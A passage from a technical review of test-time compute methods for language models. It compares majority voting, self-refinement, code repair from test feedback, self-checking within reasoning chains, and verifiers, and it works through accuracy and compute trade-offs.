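| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 of 150 | 33.3% |

Counting beat judging by 1.3 to 17.3 points, but at 7B the gap was 2 points or less and no longer statistically significant. The gap shrank because the 7B model chose the majority answer more often (last two columns). When it overruled the majority, it was still usually wrong. Judging would overtake counting only if the model were right in more than half of those cases. The 7B figures rest on very few questions, so they are weak evidence about larger models. A model trained as a verifier may do better.

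Part of the loss came from the 1.5B model's bias toward the first solution in the list, which it picked about three quarters of the time. A prompt that scored each solution separately might have worked better.

The study has other limits. It covers one family of models from 2024, stored at 8 bits per weight, with one prompt for each method and no reasoning models. With 150 questions, it could reliably detect only differences of at least five or six points. Responses stopped at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions. This cap favored voting, because a vote can still produce the right answer when a few responses are unfinished, while a method that relies on a single chain fails if that chain is cut off. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished with the 7B model, Self-Refine was still 4.5 points below voting, but the difference was no longer significant, and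 best-of-N went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above. Those were also the easier questions, so neither the full comparison nor this smaller one is conclusive for the 7B model.

Mirzaei counted only the tokens that the models wrote, which favored the methods that lost. When he added the tokens that best-of-N read, its deficit with the 3B model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

### Refining eight answers before the vote

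In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion by combining the two approaches. Their method samples eight solutions and refines each over four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticizes the result and then corrects it. A vote over the eight final versions decides the answer.

Refinement beat an eight-sample vote in 18 of 20 combinations of four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and five mathematics benchmarks. It tied in one and lost in one. The largest gain was with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, from 29.4% to 58.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 79.0% to 81.6% on the same benchmark. Some of the other benchmarks are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

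Both methods start with eight solutions in this comparison, but refinement makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls, while the vote makes 8. Thirteen of the refinement calls have to run one after another. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not scale up the vote to match.

Their paper includes a table that divides each gain in accuracy by the extra computation. Averaged over the five benchmarks, refinement gained between 1.4 and 17.1 points over voting for every 1,000 trillion extra operations. This ratio is positive whenever the method that uses more computation is more accurate, so it cannot show whether voting over more answers would have done as well.

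The same table allows a rough estimate of the computation used. If one sample takes as much computation as the single greedy answer, refinement used about 6 times as much as the eight-sample vote with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 21 to 34 times as much with the other three models. The same computation could have generated about 47 samples with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and at least 170 with each of the others.

More samples might not have closed the gap. Bilal and colleagues argue that new samples mostly repeat old ideas. When they grouped solutions to AIME 2024 problems by similarity of text, they found about 1.2 groups among 2 samples and only 2.5 among 32. But solutions with similar text can still have different answers, and the vote depends on the answers. The paper does not report a vote over 50 to 250 samples, which would test this directly.

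Bilal and colleagues also ran a version without the critique step, in which the model still rewrote each solution twice per round. Comparing this with the full version helps show what the critique itself contributed. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Eight-sample vote | Rewriting without critique | Rewriting with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | 8 | 72 | 104 |
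| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 21.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |

Rewriting without any critique kept about two thirds of the gain. The critique may account for the rest, but the version with critique also used 32 more calls. With the smaller model on MATH-500, rewriting alone accounted for 26 of the 29 points gained. That model's starting score was unusually low. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B that Mirzaei tested scored 47% with one chain on a sample of the same benchmark, and 56% with a vote over sixteen. Some of the smaller model's improvement may therefore have come from finishing or tidying its first solutions, which any second pass could do.

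The paper's worked example of a successful critique is also less convincing than it looks. The solution to a geometry problem already had the right answer, 28 degrees, before the critique. The critique included the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The revised solution did not use this equation and gave a better argument for 28 degrees. In another of the eight solutions, the answer was right in the second and third rounds but wrong in the fourth.

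Across the experiments, correcting individual solutions sometimes did more harm than good. The final vote could still improve because scattered wrong answers rarely match. The results therefore support refining several solutions and voting as a way to use a large budget on small models, but they do not show that it is the best way or that the criticism matters most.

### Mixed results with reasoning models

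Results conflict for reasoning models, which already do some checking inside a single chain of thought. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared independent samples with up to eight successive answers on AIME 2025. Independent samples did better, especially with Qwen3 and with Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Among the successive methods, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems.

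*The Sequential Edge* (2025), which also tests Qwen3 among other models, reports the reverse at matched compute. Its method refines answers in sequence, then combines them in a vote that gives more weight to answers generated with less uncertainty. The weighting could account for some of the advantage over an ordinary majority vote, so this result does not isolate the value of refinement.

### When a failed test supplies the feedback

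Software tests can show that a program is wrong without relying on the model's judgment, so the system can leave passing programs alone. With good tests, this brings the break rate close to zero, and any fix is a gain. Error messages can also give the model new information, such as which input failed and what the output should have been.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four chances to repair programs that had failed. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 points on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong result. The gains are measured against a single attempt, so they include the benefit of simply trying again. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, partly because its reasoning text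 sometimes interfered with extracting the code from its first response.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these effects on 378 MBPP problems with stricter tests. When a program failed, the model had up to eight more attempts, stopping as soon as one passed. In the first of four conditions, the model saw only the original problem. In the second, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. The third replaced the notice with the actual test output, and the fourth also required the model to explain the failure before rewriting.

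| Qwen2.5-Coder model | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | With test output | With test output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Repair from test output raised the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but it scored 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts and used twice as many tokens. At 7B, accuracy was about equal across the conditions, but adding an explanation used 2.5 times as many tokens as starting afresh. The test output had no measurable advantage over a bare notice of failure at any size, so for these models the tests were useful for deciding when to stop.

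Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, where a failed program in the prompt makes the next attempt more likely to follow the same solution. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it could not. In a separate experiment, including successful solutions to other problems in the prompt did no measurable harm, so the extra length is unlikely to be the cause.

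The penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as first attempts improved, from 13.8 points for a DeepSeek model that first solved 20% of problems to 1.9 points for the Qwen model that first solved 71%. A better first attempt is more worth keeping, which fits Arimbur's finding that repair becomes more token-efficient relative to fresh attempts as models become more capable. Both studies used short, self-contained functions, however. Repair may have a greater advantage in a large codebase, where starting again means redoing hours of work.

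How much rewriting helps also depends on the quality of the feedback. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the gains from repair were often modest, and sometimes absent, once they accounted for the extra compute it used. Gains were substantially larger when a stronger model wrote the feedback. In a small trial with GPT-4, feedback from human programmers worked better than the model's own.

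## How much of a reasoning model's own thinking is checking, and does it help?

Reasoning models check their work without a separate critique prompt. They write "wait" or "let me verify" partway through a chain of thought, and often continue after reaching an answer. On mathematics problems, roughly a sixth to a half of the chain comes after the first answer, and this text typically raises accuracy by one to four percentage points. Most checks change nothing. Whether the few corrections justify the extra tokens depends on how serious a wrong answer would be and on how else the tokens could be used.

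### How researchers find the checks

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to list every line in each reasoning chain that gave a candidate answer, right or wrong. They counted the text up to the first candidate as forward reasoning and everything after it as reflection. A program then compared the candidates with the known answer. A stretch of reflection is confirmatory if the candidates before and after it are both right or are the same wrong answer, and corrective if a right candidate follows a wrong one.

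This method cannot detect checks that happen before the first answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5 label every step. It first picked out the steps where the reasoning model comments on its own reasoning, then divided them into rethinks, which change the strategy, and rechecks, which test an earlier result. A recheck is corrective if it replaces a wrong result with the right one.

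Both methods rely on labels from another language model. In the first study, four people reviewed 426 of the candidates and accepted 94%. They saw only the lines the extractor picked, so the test does not show how many it missed. The extractor's prompt also counted restatements, so a model that repeats its answer in a closing sentence adds a "reflection" without checking anything. In the second study, a human expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7%. GPT-5 found 47 of the expert's 54 corrective rechecks, so it probably missed few.

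Labels are less reliable for finer distinctions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted steps into seventeen kinds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their automatic labels agreed with experts' labels at 0.81 overall but 0.59 when every kind counted equally, because the rare kinds were harder to label. Scores also depend on how people check the labels. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, had a model map the links between steps. It scored 0.65 out of 1 against links that people had drawn themselves, but 0.87 on other chains where people had edited the model's map. Editors may leave doubtful labels alone, which would raise the second score.

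### What the checks change

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 chains from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Text after the first candidate took up 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. (The average token counts in the paper's appendix imply a slightly lower range, 15 to 41%.)

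The 90% figure understates how useful reflection was, because most first answers were already right and every restatement counted as another confirmation. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% on first answers to 84.7% on final answers, so reflection removed about a fifth of its errors, after subtracting any right answers that it made wrong.

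Long and colleagues analysed four models and found that reflective steps often made up a third or more of a reasoning chain. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58% of these steps were rechecks, and about 85 to 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory. But under their labelling instructions, a recheck counted as confirmatory even if it missed a real error or introduced a new one. The confirmatory group therefore includes both unnecessary checks, which could be skipped to save tokens without loss, and necessary checks that failed and should have been done better.

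Checks made during the solution seem more useful than checks of a finished answer. They were also more common in the chains that Lee and colleagues labelled, at 19.1 per chain compared with 6.1. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the new step was more likely to be valid than the one it replaced, and more likely to lead to the right final answer. Kang and colleagues count most checking during the solution as forward reasoning, so their low figures for reflection do not apply to checking in general.

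### More checks on easier problems

Both studies found that models reflect more on easier problems. In Long and colleagues' study, every model had its highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, the easiest of the four benchmarks. In the other study, six of the eight models, all except DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b, gave more candidate answers per chain on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME competition problems.

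The table shows the pattern for Qwen3-8B, using averages from Kang and colleagues. The errors-removed column gives the rise in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed | Candidates per chain | Tokens before first answer | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 4.3 | 10,723 | 3,676 |
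| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 3.7 | 12,254 | 3,705 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 5.8 | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 6.1 | 7,492 | 3,326 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 6.9 | 2,522 | 2,345 |

On MATH-500, nearly half of the model's reasoning chain came after its first answer, compared with a quarter on AIME 2024. But it and the other seven models all spent fewer tokens on reflection on MATH-500. Models recheck their answers to easier problems more often, but each check is shorter.

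Both papers describe this as a mismatch between effort and difficulty. The table suggests a more favorable reading, because the checks removed two thirds of the errors on MATH-500 and almost none on AIME 2024. A model may often catch slips in problems it knows how to solve but rarely notice that its whole approach is wrong. If so, more checking on hard problems would not help much.

The figures for single benchmarks are rough, however. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate number for an answer, the real answer later looks like a correction. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on MATH-500 and 4.2 on AIME 2024, whereas the table implies drops of 5.2 and 0.4. That test used a smaller model to detect answers, and it may have stopped some chains in the wrong place.

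### Training on chains full of checks

Training on reasoning chains full of reflection makes models better, even though reflection corrects so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting these solutions off at the first through sixth candidate answers. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only 3,405 questions, about half as many as the one with the least.

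The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. With solutions written by Qwen3-8B, training on chains cut at the sixth candidate answer gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on chains cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3, although the models also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per question. With solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, better first answers added 2.65 points and later corrections 1.15. The researchers suggest that reflection exposes the model to several ways of solving the same problem.

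Training on successful corrections did not make the models better at correcting themselves. In five more training sets, the share of problems whose solution contained a correction ranged from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend. Reinforcement learning had an effect similar to that of training in the first experiment, raising one 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points.

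Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, found a similar effect in tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters. Most of the models that learned to label their own multiplication steps as right or wrong became better at multiplying, even with checking switched off. Learning to check can therefore be worth the extra training whether or not the model later checks its answers.

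### Stopping early and skipping rechecks

Kang and colleagues used two small models to shorten Qwen3-8B's chains of thought. One detects candidate answers in each new sentence. The other predicts, from the question alone, whether reflection is likely to correct an error. If it is, the system ends the chain at the third candidate answer; if not, it ends the chain at the first. This cut token use by 24.5% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, with drops of 1.4 to 5.0 points on individual benchmarks. Looser settings cut token use by 12% and lowered accuracy by one point.

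Long and colleagues tried to remove only the unnecessary rechecks and leave rethinks alone. They built a pool of 10,000 past rechecks, which GPT-5 had labelled as necessary or unnecessary. When a small classifier detects the start of a recheck, the system searches the pool for the 30 cases with the most similar surrounding text. If more than 80% of those are labelled unnecessary, it inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking, and the model usually moves on.

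About 30% of the rechecks in the pool were necessary, compared with 5 to 15% in the earlier analysis. The two figures come from different problems and labelling steps, which is another reason not to treat the share of confirmatory rechecks as a fixed property of the models.

| Method, with Qwen3-8B | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first answer (Kang and colleagues) | 29.9% | −3.8 points |
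| Stop at the first or third answer (Kang and colleagues) | 24.5% | −2.9 points |
| Suppress every recheck (Long and colleagues) | 11.4% | −1.4 points |
| Suppress rechecks using the pool (Long and colleagues) | 8.6% | +0.5 points |

*Self-Verification Dilemma* reports in its abstract that the pool saves up to 20.3% of tokens, but in the paper's results that figure comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH-500. The pool saved 16.8% there, its best result, and 8 to 9% on average across three models. Average accuracy changed by −0.9 to +0.6 points, so the safest conclusion is that the pool saves a modest share of tokens with little or no loss of accuracy.

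Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler method, which needs neither a pool nor a classifier, in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They noticed that models tend to give a lower probability to starting a reflection that only affirms earlier work, so their system blocks the word "wait" whenever its probability is low. Across five models, this shortened outputs by 8.4 to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy.

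Other systems use the model's internal state to estimate when its answer has settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after that point, and that stopping early could save 500 tokens with an accuracy loss below 2%. However, a method in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) saved 39% of reasoning tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy of full chains.

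### Is a check that rarely changes the answer wasteful?

A rare correction can still be worth its price. Suppose an answer given now is right with probability π, and the answer after further reasoning would be right with probability Φ. If the extra reasoning takes K tokens on average, and each token costs as much as λ of a right answer, then continuing is worth

Φ − π − λK.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows that predicting a chain's final result is not enough to decide when to stop, because the decision also depends on how likely the current answer is to be right. Two chains may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other, the first should stop and the second should continue.

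In the early-stopping results, the version with two small models saved 3,711 tokens per question but produced 2.9 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Leaving the reflection in therefore used about 128,000 more tokens for each error it avoided, which comes to about 41 cents at GLM-5's rate of $3.20 per million output tokens. That is well worth paying for a calculation that an engineer will rely on, but not for practice questions.

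The tokens used for reflection might help more if they were used to sample extra chains. Four shortened chains use about as many tokens as three full ones, and a vote over the four might be more accurate than a vote over the three. Kang and colleagues compare only single chains, so we can't tell from their experiment whether reflection is the best use of the token budget.

A check that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful, but only if it would have detected an error. Suppose 90% of answers are right, and a check flags half of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. An answer that passes is then right 94.6% of the time, and a person can review the rest. If the check flags only 5% of the wrong answers, one that passes is right 90.3% of the time, so passing gives the user almost no extra confidence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 chains with steps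 that came after the model had settled on an answer. Those steps made up 30.9% of each chain on average and never changed the answer, so confirmation from them is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a perfect stopping rule could gain. They took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had a correct answer, and had it continue reasoning from each point four times. The model lost the correct answer 3.6% of the time on average, and most losses came from a few problems. When the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and giving a different one, the model was right only 32.2% of the time if it answered immediately, but 93.6% of the time after further reasoning, almost as often as without the false claim.

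Using the right answers to stop each chain at its best point would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, while saving 39% of tokens. None of the practical rules tested both raised accuracy and saved tokens. These tests used only 110 and 80 chains, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but they suggest that early stopping mainly saves money.

### When self-checking should help

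Yu and colleagues worked out how good a checker has to be. In their model, a solution consists of n steps, and each proposed step is right with probability μ. The checker rejects a right step with probability e₋ and accepts a wrong one with probability e₊. After each rejection, the model tries the step again. The share of accepted steps that are right is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is greater than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1. Random guessing gives a sum of 1, so with an unlimited budget, any checker that is better than chance improves accuracy.

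False rejections use up the budget of attempts. A successful solution with n steps takes, on average, n divided by the probability that the checker accepts an attempted step. With ten steps, each right with probability μ = 0.9, unchecked solutions are right 35% of the time. A checker that accepts half of the wrong steps and rejects 10% of the right ones raises this to 55%, and the model needs about 11.6 attempts. If the checker rejects 40% of the right steps instead, accuracy is 41% and the model needs about 17 attempts.

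This condition is much easier to meet than the one for rewriting a finished answer, because a false rejection only leads to another attempt, while a bad rewrite permanently replaces a right answer. The result assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a rejected step may be a sign that the model cannot handle the problem, and Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false rejections is then stricter.

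Their experiments with tiny models may also explain why so many checks confirm what came before. Reinforcement learning made the models reject fewer right steps but accept more wrong ones, so it mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. False rejections used up the limited training budget, so a lenient checker earned more reward. Nobody has shown that this happens in large models.

### Why models miss their own mistakes

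Large models can detect some errors without mentioning them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into chains of thought. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of the mistakes on grade-school problems. Yet in 55 to 78% of cases, the chain ended with a wrong result but the model still gave the right final answer.

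The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter version reached a wrong result in 17.5% of its ordinary chains, and it reasoned wrongly but still gave the right final answer in only 1.9% of all cases. An inserted mistake may be easy to notice because the model would not have made it, whereas its own mistakes often come from gaps in what it knows.

Phan and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity when it silently recovered with its activity in ordinary runs. They added the average difference, which they call a critique vector, to the model's internal state as it worked. On one benchmark, this raised the share of errors the models detected in other solutions by about 5 points, without extra training. On ordinary mathematics problems the gains were mostly small, and in some cases the model became more likely to reject correct work.

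A more demanding prompt may also help. Chen and colleagues found that checks after the first answer were mostly superficial in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another open reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all formatting errors, while QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. For 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to fix, the researchers then prompted the models to consider what had caused the error, what the alternatives were and how to change strategy. The models fixed 43 (69.3%).

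All 62 answers were known to be wrong, so the prompt could not change a right answer to a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 was right 87% of the time on the study's larger set of AIME problems. At that accuracy, fixing 69.3% of errors would add 9 percentage points, but changing about one in ten right answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain. The experiment also did not compare the prompt with a plain second attempt, which might have fixed some of the same answers with fewer tokens.

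## When is a separate verifier worth its compute?

A separate verifier is worth its compute when the samples often include right answers, but too few to win a majority vote, and the verifier rarely accepts wrong ones. On easier questions, or with a small compute budget, a majority vote over more samples usually does better. Small models that weren't trained to judge answers did worse than a majority vote when they chose among their own samples. A separate verifier is more likely to help because it can be a stronger model, a model trained to judge, or a program.

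### Kinds of verifier

A scoring verifier, also called a reward model, reads a solution and returns a number without writing any text. A generative verifier takes far longer because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict such as "yes" or "no". The system can use the probability of "yes" as a score and average several verdicts on the same solution.

Either kind of verifier can judge a solution as a whole or step by step. A scoring verifier that rates each step is called a process reward model. Checking steps can expose a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and can also guide an unfinished one.

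Mechanical checks are programs, so they use no model tokens. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Someone has to write the tests or translate the problem into formal language before these checks can run.

### When judging is easier than solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. To check a proposed root of an equation, a verifier only has to substitute it and do the arithmetic. But to check a count of the arrangements that satisfy a rule, it has to follow the reasoning or solve the problem again, and it may repeat the solver's mistake if it is no stronger than the solver.

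*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge difficult mathematics. It used 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions as right or wrong, and 29 verifiers then judged the same steps.

Weak verifiers failed by accepting most wrong steps. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of right steps but caught only about 10% of wrong ones, while Qwen3-14B accepted about 94% and caught about 37%. These rates are calculated from two different averages the paper reports of each verifier's accuracy on right and wrong steps. The best verifier, GPT-5, had accuracies on right and wrong steps that averaged 86.5%.

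The three solvers also judged their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but a verifier that accepts every step would be correct as often as the solver was. The result therefore shows only that the models usually rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

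Verification can help or hurt depending on which model does the checking. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took four samples per problem from small open models and, when the answers differed, called a checker once to compare them. A stronger model as checker beat the four-sample vote by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. When the solver checked its own samples with the same prompt, it scored 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points below the vote. The solver judged its own solutions sound about ten times as often as the stronger checker did.

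The check used 44 to 100% as much compute as the four samples, enough for about two to four more samples. A stronger model could also answer the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that verifiers' reported gains over voting mix skill at choosing an answer with skill at the task.

A vote is also evidence, so a checker's verdict should overturn it only if the verdict is strong enough. Agrawal and colleagues compare the minority answer's odds of being right after the verdict with the majority answer's odds before it. Suppose the majority answer is right two thirds of the time (odds of 2 to 1) and the minority answer 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). To justify switching to the minority answer, the checker's approval has to be more than eight times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. If a checker accepts 98% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, its approval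 is only about 1.1 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one.

### The cost of checking every sample

Suppose a model with P parameters writes S solutions of T tokens each, and the same model then verifies each solution V times. Let λ be the length of a verification relative to a solution, so that each verification has λT tokens. At 2P operations per token, the solutions take 2PTS operations and the verifications take 2PTS × λV. Dividing the total by 2PT, the cost of one solution, gives

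C(S, V) = S(1 + λV).

Suppose a model generates eight solutions and each is verified four times, with each verification using twice the compute of a solution (λ = 2). The total is 8 × (1 + 4 × 2) = 72 times the compute of one solution, and verification accounts for 64 of that. The fair comparison is therefore a vote over 72 solutions, not eight.

This formula leaves out the tokens that the verifier reads. In the example, the verifier reads a full solution 32 times, which adds 32 solution lengths of input, or eight if the system caches each solution and reuses it.

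The formula also changes for a scoring verifier, which writes nothing. If the verifier has r times as many parameters as the solver, reading a solution takes about r times as much arithmetic as writing it did, so the total is about S(1 + r). With a 7-billion-parameter verifier and a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, each sample takes 5.7 times as much arithmetic as it would without the verifier, though the reading increases the wait by much less.

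### Generative verification at matched compute

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) used the formula to compare generative verification with voting. Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A version of the same model, trained on GPT-4o's verifications, judged each solution up to 32 times. The system returned the solution with the highest average score.

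At equal compute, voting was better than the verifier on small budgets. The verifier needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. It looks efficient only if one ignores the compute used for verdicts. With 32 verdicts on each solution, it matched voting using a quarter as many solutions. But when each verdict takes twice as much compute as a solution (λ = 2), each checked solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones.

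The factor of 128 is close to the largest the experiment could measure. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the largest verification run, with 256 solutions and 32 verdicts on each, used as much compute as generating 16,640 solutions.

The pattern was similar for other models and tasks. In the table, "prompted verifier" means the solver itself without extra training, and compute is given relative to voting.

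| Solver and benchmark | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | Nearly doubled | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond | Prompted | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
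| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. The GPQA-Diamond sample had only 64 questions, so a 2.5% gain is fewer than two questions. The values of λ come from the limits on output length, not from measured lengths, so the true ratios could be higher or lower.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a trained verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute to reach the same accuracy as a prompted one.

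The benefit was also larger on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% at the highest MATH difficulty level. On easy problems, voting leaves little room for improvement. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), voting chose the correct answer about 99% of the time when most samples were correct, and a verifier gave no further improvement.

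Harder problems are also harder for a verifier to judge. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) used a process reward model to guide Llama-3.1-8B and choose among ten attempts. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.8% for a single answer to 65.4%, but the gains were weaker at the hardest level, where the reward model's scores were less reliable. A verifier therefore helps most on problems that the solver can't answer consistently but the verifier can still judge.

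Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget C between solutions and verdicts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57, and the best number of verdicts per solution grew as C^0.39. A system with ten times the budget should therefore use about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts per solution. The number of solutions needs to grow faster because a verifier can only choose an answer that the solver has produced.

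### Longer verdicts and more verdicts

In the compute formula, four short verdicts count the same as one verdict four times as long. On olympiad proofs, the longer verdict seems to be the better use of tokens. Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, where random guessing gives 50. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-20b's score from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120b's from 61.5 to 74.6.

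The researchers then took the majority of up to 16 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20b for each step, which barely changed the score. They suggest that a proof must be checked one step after another, so more time on each step helps more than several rushed readings.

A vote over verdicts also amplifies a shared bias, just as a vote over answers does. If each short verdict has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong step, a majority of 15 verdicts accepts it about 95% of the time. Averaging more verdicts helped in the Llama-3.1-8B experiments, but that verifier had special training and judged easier problems.

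### False positives put a ceiling on best-of-N

Some verification errors cannot be overcome with more samples. Suppose a system generates programs until one passes a set of tests. Each program is right with probability p, and the tests pass every right program and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The earlier formula for retrying rejected steps applies here too. With no false rejections, the program that the system returns is right with probability

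p / [p + (1 − p)f].

This expression does not include the number of attempts, so making more attempts raises the chance that some program passes but not the chance that a passing program is right. If p is 20% and f is 5%, the returned program is right 83% of the time. If p is only 2%, with the same f, it is right 29% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how an imperfect verifier limits the gains from resampling on the Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set of tests to check which passing programs were correct. Weaker models had more false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the original tests. In many cases, a weaker model could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

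The ceiling matters more when a wrong answer does damage. Suppose a right program has a value of 1 and a wrong one that passes the tests has a value of −c. Accepting a program that passes is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). At c = 4, that chance must be above 80%. The tasks that still have no passing program after many attempts tend to be the hardest, so a program that passes late is more likely to be wrong.

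Stroebl and colleagues tried costs from 0 to 8 and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. For some weak models, the best number was zero because the expected harm from false positives outweighed the benefit of correct programs.

A proof checker avoids this ceiling because it does not accept invalid proofs. If it rejects a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time, the system only has to try again. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the original problem.

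### Cheaper verifiers

Newer methods aim to use less compute by sampling fewer solutions, shortening the verifier's verdict or checking fewer candidates. They do save compute in some cases, but the savings depend on what the researchers counted and which baseline they compared against.

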